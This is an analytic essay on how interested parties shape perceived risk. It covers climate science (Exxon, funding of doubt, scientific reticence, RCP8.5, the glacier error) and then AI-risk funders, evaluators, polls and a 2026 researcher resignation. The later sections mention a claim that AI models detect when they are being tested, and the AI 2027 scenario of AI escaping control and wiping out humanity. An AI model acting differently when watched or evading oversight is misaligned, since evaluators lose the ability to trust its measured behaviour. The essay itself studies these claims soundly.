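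These interests are a reason to check the numbers, which anyone can do because the projections and temperature records are public. A better objection is that the forecasts were uncertain when they were made. Exxon's scientists couldn't know in 1982 that their forecast would come true, and models built on similar assumptions can all be wrong together. A company could fairly have said so then. But the ranges Exxon's scientists gave excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming, and by 2004 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had been reporting a detectable human influence for nine years.

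Five of the 12 documents containing projections were scientific papers that anyone could read, and Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists, but no more. An outsider could therefore have checked Exxon's public statements in the 1990s without the leaked memos, by asking scientists who didn't work for an oil company.

### Paying for doubt

Much of the public case against climate science in the United States came from think tanks and advocacy groups. *Institutionalizing delay*, a 2014 study by the sociologist Brulle, examined the finances of 91 of them from 2003 to 2010. Together they had an annual income of just over $900 million. Brulle could trace an average of $64 million a year, about 7% of that, to grants from 140 foundations, most of them conservative. He also found signs that donors increasingly hid their identity by giving through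 intermediaries.

Much of the $900 million had nothing to do with climate change, as Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* pointed out, so the figure is not the cost of a campaign against climate science. The groups include the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, which also work on taxes, welfare and other subjects. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies the funding of nonprofits, accused Brulle of a double standard. In 2011 he had objected when another researcher, Matthew Nisbet, counted the total spending of environmental groups, because, he said, much of it went to unrelated work. The Center is a party to the dispute, but its complaint is fair, because researchers should accept or reject the method for both sides.

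Brulle (2021) tried to fix this problem by estimating how much of the money directly supported work on climate change. The new data ran to 2018, and the researchers couldn't identify the sources of 74% of the contributions, according to the Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021). Brulle directs research at the network. The hidden donors could include oil companies, but also wealthy people who simply dislike regulation, so it is hard to judge how much the fossil fuel industry contributed.

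In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a few prominent American physicists who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and finally global warming. Some had worked with the tobacco industry, but Oreskes and Conway attributed much of their motivation to a conviction, formed in the Cold War, that environmental rules were a step toward socialism. One of the physicists, William Nierenberg, had led a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report on climate change. His son Nicolas and two co-authors rejected Oreskes' account of it, arguing that the report reflected the views of the scientists on the committee, not Nierenberg's politics.

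If Oreskes and Conway are right, a reader who looked only for payments would have missed part of the bias. Money could still have had a large effect without changing the speakers' minds, because a foundation can pay people who already agree with it to speak more often. Brulle's figures measure how well funded the groups were, but not how many people they persuaded.

### Scientists and the side of least drama

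Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, though critics have often accused them of exaggerating to win attention and grants. They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and call the result "erring on the side of least drama".

Brysse and colleagues draw their evidence from earlier comparisons of IPCC forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year on average, but satellites measured 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank far more in 2007 than the models had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Temperature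 forecasts were more accurate. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, forecast more warming than occurred, and that later reports were roughly right. Some of the comparisons they cite use much the same data, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' caution partly to concern for their reputations. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in early February they warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency called the episode "Chicken Little research". NASA responded that it would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story to tell. A severe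 ozone hole did open over the Arctic in 2011, which made the 1992 warning look less foolish. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

Scientists face the same imbalance as the water agency in the earlier example. A scientist who raises a false alarm is personally embarrassed, while one who says too little shares the blame with the whole field. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that many scientists' best guesses about climate change were more pessimistic than those the IPCC published. Scientists may also be cautious without political pressure. Geologists were slow to accept that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because the idea seemed too dramatic, though no industry was pressing them to reject it.

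An IPCC decision about Antarctica shows how caution can produce a low estimate even when no one deliberately lowers it. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers had found that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models simulated. The IPCC could not reliably calculate how fast the ice would flow into the sea, so it assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant. It projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100 and explained what it had left out. Soon afterward, some scientists published estimates as high as two meters. Several scientists who worked on the report defended the choice as the best judgment possible at the time, but a reader who missed the explanation would have thought 59 centimeters was close to the worst case.

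The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, found these examples of scientific reticence unconvincing. He thought they showed that scientists prefer results they can calculate, not that scientists avoid drama. Many scientists had made dramatic forecasts, he wrote, and a few had extended a curve, without any physical reason to do so, to predict that Arctic summer ice would soon vanish. He had criticized those forecasts as badly founded. He also noted that the idea of reticence is convenient for anyone who wants to dismiss a scientist who rejects a doomsday scenario.

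Stefan Rahmstorf, who later helped write the Exxon study, replied underneath that scientists who make dramatic forecasts are exceptions. He added that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, and that reports written by consensus tend toward what everyone can accept.

Oreskes co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, the Exxon study and the paper on least drama, so they are not three independent judgments of who distorted the science. But the funding of the least-drama paper complicates any simple suspicion of bias. Some of it came through a research program that the oil company BP paid for, and BP had no obvious reason to want a finding that climate scientists were too cautious.

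Later measurements support the thesis for ice better than for the climate as a whole. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise almost 8 centimeters over the next 30 years, and it rose 9. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimeter. Slangen and Palmer found that the projections in the IPCC's 2013 report agree closely with observations. But according to Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson's *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*, a summary by a group that campaigns to protect the world's ice, Greenland and Antarctica together raised the sea by 12.3 millimeters between 2007 and 2017, in line with that report's most pessimistic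 projections. Scientists look timid if the comparison starts with the IPCC's 2001 report, but accurate if it starts with the 1996 report.

### Hot models and a worst case

Since 2013, climate researchers have made two well-documented errors that overstated the risk. One was about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Modeling groups around the world run the same experiments so that researchers can compare their models. In the latest completed round, 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5°C. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists in Carbon Brief, explains that studies found these models poor at reproducing past temperatures. The models also conflicted with other evidence, which put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.5°C to 4°C.

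The IPCC had usually averaged all the models, but its 2021 report gave less weight to those that fitted the historical record badly. This lowered the warming projected for 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario. Many researchers who study effects such as heat waves and crop losses kept using the simple average, so their results were too severe. A guest post in Carbon Brief attributes this to a lack of awareness and of easy tools for correcting the models. It supports keeping the models that project the most warming for studying unlikely disasters, since it still puts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%.

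The other error concerns RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and the world burns five times as much coal. Its designers meant it as a high case, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios that assumed no climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), describe how it became common to present it as "business as usual". They partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers who write such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Researchers also had an innocent reason to like extreme scenarios, since the effects of large emissions are easier to distinguish from natural variation. RCP8.5 also gave journalists more dramatic findings to report.

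RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 3.5°C for the average scenario without climate policy. Anyone who used RCP8.5 to represent a world without new climate policies therefore overstated the expected warming. In 2017 two researchers questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario to happen, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked colleagues to stop treating it as the most likely outcome.

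*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the scenarios for the next round of models, calls such high emissions implausible. It cites the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends, and acknowledges that plausibility is a subjective judgment. In July, *The Retreat Continues*, by Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, reported that the final version of the new highest scenario had less than half as much carbon dioxide.

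President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most climate regulation, said the RCP8.5 scenario had misinformed numerous costly rules. Both had an interest in discrediting climate policy, but the complaint about how people used RCP8.5 was sound, and climate scientists had made it six years earlier. That complaint doesn't show that the physics was wrong, because a scenario is an assumption about emissions, not a forecast of how the climate responds to them. Severe warming also remains possible. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the new medium scenario leads to 2.8°C by 2100, with a range from 2.1°C to 3.7°C.

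Errors that understate climate change and errors that overstate it tend to come from different kinds of work. The understatements come mostly from the IPCC's reports on physical science, whose authors negotiate every estimate. The overstatements did the most damage in studies of how warming affects people and nature, whose authors take their climate projections from other researchers. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but describing climate scientists as having a single bias would be a mistake.

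### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The best-known exaggeration in an IPCC report came from a campaign group. In 2007, the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if the earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation group. WWF had taken the date, which no published research supported, from a 1999 article in *New Scientist* magazine that relied on the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain.

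In a 2010 letter to the journal *Science*, the glaciologists Graham Cogley, Jeffrey Kargel, Georg Kaser and Cornelis van der Veen traced the history of the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. They calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had over the previous four decades. They found a 1996 report forecasting that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink drastically by 2350, and suggested that someone had mixed up the digits. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010 and admitted that it had not applied its own standards of evidence.

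This is a clear example of social amplification, because the claim passed through a scientist, a magazine, a campaign group and an official panel, and each made it more believable without adding evidence. WWF had an interest in an early date, but it was repeating what a glaciologist had apparently said. The IPCC, whose job was to check such claims, did more than WWF to give the date authority. Shortly before the IPCC had to retract the claim, its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed as "voodoo science" an Indian government paper that found less cause for alarm about the glaciers. Yet the IPCC's volume on physical science, which glacier specialists helped write, had never contained the date.

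Critics used the error to attack climate science in general. The error was serious because hundreds of millions of people live downstream of the glaciers, but one unsupported date in a regional chapter gives little reason to doubt the forecast of global temperature, which rested on separate evidence.

### Twelve years to save the planet

Campaigners took their most famous deadline from the IPCC, which reported in October 2018 that holding warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and activists turned this into a warning that humanity had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe, and some politicians said the world would end in 12 years.

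Myles Allen, a lead author of the report, objected to the slogan in 2019. He asked protesters to stop saying that something globally terrible would happen in 2030, because climate change was already doing harm and would do more with each additional half degree. The IPCC had described what it would take to meet a target and had not predicted that the climate would collapse on a particular date. Defenders of the slogan could answer that a government that waited until 2030 to act would miss the target, and that most people will never read a report about emission pathways.

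A precise deadline attracts attention, but it expires. Hausfather and colleagues now regard keeping warming below 1.5°C as a lost cause, and the new scenarios largely rule out limiting warming to that level without first exceeding it. The world will not end in 2030, and people who remember the slogan may conclude that the scientists were wrong, even though the scientists never said it. Organizations can reduce this problem by explaining what happens after the deadline, though this somewhat weakens the slogan.

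### Do alarming messages work?

Frightening people about the climate may help campaigners less than they expect. The largest experiment so far suggests that alarm makes people talk more than it makes them act. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

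A message that aroused negative emotions with bleak facts increased people's willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other approach. The best methods for raising belief and policy support, making climate change feel closer to home and writing a letter to someone in a future generation, raised them by only 2 or 3%. The effects were mostly limited to people who were not already skeptical. None of the 11 approaches led people to plant more trees, and several reduced the number they planted. This fits the smaller German experiment, which found no sign that anxiety increased donations to a tree-planting charity.

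Because organizations gain from attention, an issue entrepreneur could still have a reason to send alarming messages that people share but don't act on.

Alarming messages can also produce distrust, although there is less evidence for this. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer found that dire messages increased skepticism about global warming among people who strongly believed that the world is just, but their samples were small. The criticism of NASA in 1992 and the reaction to the glacier error suggest that a mistaken warning can produce more distrust than a frightening but accurate one.

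Some researchers have argued that scientists hide the worst cases to keep people hopeful. Schmidt doubts this, because a scientist would have to believe that the truth discourages people and be willing to lose credibility if anyone found out. He thinks nobody can predict the effect of a message reliably enough to justify exaggerating or understating the facts.

### Why knowing the interests was not enough

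Some organizations had an interest in raising the perceived risk of climate change, and others in lowering it. Scientists in universities, governments and an oil company still made a central forecast of about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is roughly what happened. Someone in 1990 who ignored every interested party, including the oil companies, the environmental groups and the scientists who needed grants, would have had nobody left to consult. An estimate halfway between the companies' public doubts and the scientists' forecasts would have been too low.

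Exxon is a clear example of why a company's interests alone are a poor guide to the accuracy of its claims. It had the same interest in selling oil in 1982, when its scientists gave managers an accurate briefing on global warming, as in 1999, when its chief executive made a misleading public statement disparaging climate models. The audience had changed from managers, who needed a good forecast to plan investments that would last for decades, to the public, who might support restrictions on oil if they believed the forecast. Knowing Exxon's interest would have given an outsider reason to distrust its reassurances, but estimating how much the earth would warm required physics and temperature records.

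People often compare AI to climate change, but AI lacks most of what settled the climate debate. Global temperature is a single quantity that independent groups have measured for more than a century. Researchers can measure how well AI systems perform on tests, but not the risk of losing control of them. Physicists could calculate the effect of carbon dioxide from a well-tested theory, while nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from an AI system's abilities. Outside scientists could also build climate models as good as Exxon's, whereas a few companies control the most capable AI systems and decide who may examine them.

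The dispute over ice sheets is a closer comparison to the dispute over AI risk than the forecast of global temperature is. Scientists had poor models of how the ice would break up, little experience of similar events, and reason to fear a sudden change that the existing record would not reveal. Experts disagreed most under these conditions, and some of the most careful ones published an estimate that left out the worst possibility.

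## Groups funded to warn about AI

Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from nonprofits that would lose most of their purpose if people stopped taking the danger seriously. They are issue entrepreneurs, like Greenpeace or the Soil Association. Unlike Greenpeace, which lives on donations from millions of ordinary people, most AI-risk groups rely on a few very rich donors, so their income depends more on keeping those donors' confidence than on frightening the public.

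The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the best-known campaigner, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how to control advanced AI for two decades before turning to public campaigning. METR measures what AI models can do on their own, and companies sometimes let it test a model before release. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to improve itself and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity.

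### Who pays

Much of the money comes from people close to effective altruism, a movement whose members use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good. Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many members took jobs at the leading AI companies because they think AI could destroy humanity and hope to make it safe. Trump administration officials now attack the movement by name.

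The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. The gift was worth about $665 million on paper at the time. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors.

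Other donors care more about harms AI is already causing, such as lost jobs and discrimination. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI. The program also covers education, culture and democracy, so only part of the money will pay for research or campaigning on these harms.

### The critics' argument

Critics on the left and the right, who agree on little else, make much the same case against the groups that warn of extinction:

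1. A handful of donors with similar beliefs pay for most of the work.
2. The organizations they pay hire people who already share those beliefs.
3. The same donors pay for polls, videos and journalism, so the public mistakes one message for many independent ones.
4. Therefore, the public thinks AI is more dangerous than it is.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Money and selection can make a message louder and more uniform, but such a message can still be correct, as the forecasts of global warming were. Critics also need to show that the donors' beliefs are wrong, and they can't show that from how the donors spend their money. The first three premises do support the more modest claim that if ten groups with the same donors and friends give the same warning, an outsider shouldn't count it as ten separate judgments.

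### Concentrated money

Some funders of work on extinction risk from AI have ties to one another and to Anthropic. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports findings by Parker Thayer, a researcher who traces such networks. According to Thayer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support many of the same people, and their donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic. Staff also move between the funders and the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Carlsmith's own move to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A safety group that criticizes Anthropic may therefore be criticizing a company that its donor partly owns.

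Donors' investments in Anthropic don't obviously push the groups toward alarm. A donor with Anthropic shares would gain from rules that kept out smaller rivals, but would lose from a halt to development. Tallinn helped to found FLI, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. An effective ban would cost him money. Ough says that Moskovitz and Tallinn would explain their investments as a way of steering a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. That explanation suits them, but greed alone doesn't explain why anyone would pay for a campaign to stop a business he has invested in.

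Dependence on donors probably affects what these groups leave unwritten more than what they publish. A research institute that concluded the danger was small would weaken its case for its next grant, and its director would know this even if the donor said nothing. Buterin's gift to FLI is a partial exception, because he can't take back money he has already given.

### Staff who already believe

The second premise is also mostly true, because people who think AI extinction is a fantasy rarely apply to work at an institute that tries to prevent it. The earlier example of 1,000 experts showed how such a group can give honest estimates that average three times the profession's.

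*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) is a satire about who gets to regulate AI. It asks readers to imagine that the government had left drone safety to people who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans, while the aviation experts sat at home unemployed. Greenwood's serious point is that safety researchers and the company staff they are supposed to check live in the same San Francisco Bay Area houses, read the same websites and go to the same parties. Friends are poor at inspecting each other's work, and they tend to reinforce each other's beliefs, as in the informational cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

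Greenwood adds that the fear of extinction has pushed aside work on present harms. Attention is limited, as Bryce and colleagues found when COVID-19 reduced news coverage of other risks. But Greenwood also blames the Trump administration's treatment of universities and nonprofits, and the Humanity AI pledge suggests that donors still support work on present harms. The public still cares about them too. Polls that Greenwood herself cites show Americans increasingly worried about jobs, data centers and scams.

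Some evidence suggests that people in these organizations can reach conclusions their beliefs wouldn't suggest. Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the assumptions behind its grants, which he summarizes as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A funder that hires its own staff to check its assumptions may get the answer it expects. In 2023, however, Open Philanthropy also held an essay contest on the subject for outsiders and gave both top prizes to skeptical essays. One argued that, judging by financial markets, investors don't expect AI to transform the economy within decades, and the other that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control.

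In a study published in July 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could do with AI tools, and found that they took 19% longer with the tools of early 2025. This was inconvenient for anyone who wanted to show that AI was about to take over its own development. The result is now old, but its publication is some evidence that METR's staff report what they measure even when it doesn't support that view.

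When a group selects people who share its beliefs, those beliefs can bias a forecast more easily than a measurement, because nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives. Shared beliefs are therefore a stronger reason to discount a scenario such as *AI 2027* than a timed experiment.

### Polls, reporters and influencers

The choice of question can make a poll's result more alarming, even when the poll is conducted honestly. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned YouGov to survey voters in July 2023, and 76% said that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Three months earlier, YouGov had run its own poll asking how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe that AI could eventually threaten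 humanity without being concerned about it.

Recent poll results also vary with wording. A *Politico* poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That falls between the results of the two 2026 polls described earlier, one asking whether extinction was likely and the other whether people were concerned. A campaign group that wants a high number can ask about concern, and a company that wants a low one can ask about likelihood, so readers need to know a poll's wording more than its sponsor.

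Donors are also unlikely to have invented the public's fear. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, about their fears and hopes for AI. They compared the answers with *Time* magazine's published interviews with 100 influential people in the field. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation. Moreira and colleagues, who work for universities and the telecoms company Nokia, suspect that some of the influential people did so to draw attention away from how much money they hoped to make. The public's fear may have come from science fiction as easily as from campaigners, and the survey can't show which.

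Funders' influence on journalism is harder to judge. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, objects to a fellowship that uses a Democratic donor's money to pay for reporting on AI at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and the *Guardian*. It argues that "he who pays for the beat will, given enough time, shape the beat." The best-known program of this kind, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, places reporters in newsrooms and says that its donors have no influence over what they write.

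An editor can have complete control over every article and still publish more about AI risk because an outside funder pays the reporter. Any bias would be in the choice of topic. Many foundations pay for reporting on health or climate in the same way, and readers can reasonably ask newspapers to disclose such funding beside each story.

The donors pay for videos more openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that FLI had funded 30 projects since starting a program for digital media the year before. Some of the resulting videos didn't discuss extinction, but explained how fast AI was improving or showed existing systems behaving unexpectedly. According to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI have supplied about 60% of the $800,000 that another program wants to raise. That program requires its creators to post every day, which makes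 it hard to treat a complicated subject carefully. Groups friendly to the AI industry also pay influencers.

Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that the Instagram account of Humans First, a campaign that claims to speak for everyday Americans, was once made up almost entirely of staff from organizations close to effective altruism. Most campaigns begin with a few committed people, so the account's early makeup proves little. But if few ordinary people have joined since, the group's claim to represent them is misleading, whether or not the laws it wants are good.

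### Why evaluators may say too little

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR Anthropic's favored evaluator and compares AI safety experts with the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation. The foundation campaigns against what it regards as online censorship. It complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact bears on whether METR's tests are sound. Any federal influence on RAND would currently come from an administration that opposes AI regulation.

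The foundation makes a stronger point when it notes the pressure for a law that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Such a law would bring evaluators money and influence, so they do gain something if politicians become alarmed.

An evaluator needs AI companies' permission to do its job. METR has said that it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to their models. That access matters more to METR than a fee would. A company that dislikes a report can give METR less time with its next model, or none, without explaining why. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report. METR added that this wasn't true of its other reports.

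A reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything before giving its approval, and an evaluator that expects a review may soften a sentence before anyone asks. METR is in the same position as the regulators Freudenburg described, who rely on an industry for information, except that regulators usually have legal powers and METR has none. Critics who accuse evaluators of exaggerating risk seldom mention this pressure, perhaps because it would lead evaluators to understate risk.

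Giving evaluators a legal right of access to AI models would weaken the companies' power over them but strengthen their financial interest in being needed. Funding evaluators through a general levy on AI companies, and having a public body assign them to models, would reduce both problems.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

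*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements with similar warnings, most from people more senior than Coxon. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's first post passed 100 million within days, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that it had reached 169 million by September 13.

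Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that his former colleague Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In Congress, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence.

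Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Fortune (2026) thought this shielded him from the charge that he stood to make millions, but it does so only in part, because he still holds shares in OpenAI. If talk of superintelligence excites investors, as critics of AI companies believe, his warning could have raised the value of those shares.

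A week later, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputed that Coxon was an ordinary programmer who became frightened by what he saw. Ben Goertzel is a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any task, and runs an organization that tries to build it, so worry about such systems is bad for his work. He wrote that in 2021, before working on advanced AI models, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which has reportedly taken money from funds linked to effective altruism. In 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from the scholarship program of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though Goertzel admits he can't confirm the exact figure. He adds that 80,000 Hours, an organization in the same movement, has long advised its readers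 to join the leading AI companies and change them from within.

Goertzel concludes that Coxon belonged to an organized network and chose his moment with its help, though he grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Thayer made a similar charge. He found that accounts belonging to people who warn about AI extinction had spread the thread in its first minutes, and he thought it suspicious that Coxon had resigned so close to the release of Sanders's bill. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the episode a "psy op" whose groundwork had been laid long before. Goertzel's and Thayer's accusations are not entirely independent, because Goertzel took the scholarship figure from the Capital Research Center, where Thayer has worked. The center is the conservative group that had criticized Brulle's figures on climate funding.

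The newsletter Obsolete answers that no fake grassroots campaign can get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. But this reply is incomplete, since a small group can start something that then spreads on its own. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade may depend on little more than which accounts repeat a post first.

The same network existed during the earlier resignations of Leike and Sharma, with the same donors and presumably many of the same accounts, but their warnings reached a fraction of the audience. So the network can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger at data centers does. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in one poll feared that they would raise electricity prices. Similarly, the British backlash against GM food came when the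 public was already worried about beef. People who fear AI were the first to share the warning, but they would have done so without any coordination.

No published messages or payment records show that Coxon planned the resignation with others. Such evidence would show that he had help with publicity, but not that he was wrong.

### What an earlier belief does to a resignation

Goertzel is right that the popular story is incomplete. If Coxon feared AI before he entered the industry, outsiders can learn less from his resignation about what goes on there than if he had arrived with no opinion.

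The size of the loss depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the resignation is if conditions inside the companies are alarming than if they aren't. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% belief that they are. The chances in this table are invented for illustration:

| Researcher | Chance of a public resignation if conditions are alarming | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | The outsider's 10% becomes |
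|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had no earlier opinion | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 69% |
| Already feared AI | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% |

Even this overstates what one resignation can show, because the AI companies employ many people who feared AI before they joined. If 30 of them each had a 10% chance of leaving in protest when nothing was badly wrong, the chance that at least one would leave would be 96%. Under alarming conditions it would be almost 100%, so hearing of one such resignation should hardly change the outsider's view. By the table's figures, about three of the 30 would resign in calm conditions and six in alarming ones, so the number of resignations would be more informative.

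A person's earlier beliefs cast much less doubt on specific statements that other people can check. Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when people are testing them, which the companies' own researchers can confirm or deny. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence carries weight because making such a plan is close to his job and because the admission embarrassed his employer. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, which weakened his own case. Someone interested only in doing damage would have kept quiet about it. Coxon's earlier beliefs do matter for his main complaint, which was a judgment about what competition would push the companies to do later.

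He lost the Anthropic shares in making that judgment public, and a statement that harms its speaker's interests is harder to attribute to personal gain. But he may have gained standing. According to Goertzel, he told *Time* that he hopes to explain the next few years of AI to the public, as the AI Futures Project does, and a famous resignation is a strong qualification for that work.

An earlier belief isn't a sign of bad judgment either. Coxon may have worried in 2021 because he had read the arguments and found them convincing, and three years inside the industry didn't change his mind. It would help to know how many others arrived with the same fear and lost it. Outsiders rarely hear from them, because a researcher who stops worrying has no reason to resign.

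## AI companies that warn about their own products

Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI could kill everyone, but Anthropic gives much the same warning. In October 2026, it told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while asking them to fund more AI development. Exxon did roughly the opposite when it shared its scientists' climate forecasts with its managers but reassured the public.

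Critics have three main explanations for why a company would warn about its own product. Some think the warnings advertise how capable AI is. Others think they distract people from harms that AI is already causing, or that the companies want rules that would shut out their rivals. An explanation can be true of one company and false of another, so each explanation needs to be tested separately for each company.

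### Do the warnings sell AI?

Serazio made the advertising argument about Amodei's September essay. The argument's premises are that a technology that could end civilization must be extraordinarily capable and that investors and customers pay more for capable technology. A company would then profit from alarm and have a reason to overstate the danger. If so, the company would warn most vividly where investors are reading, talk more about the power of its products than about their defects, and attract money by doing so.

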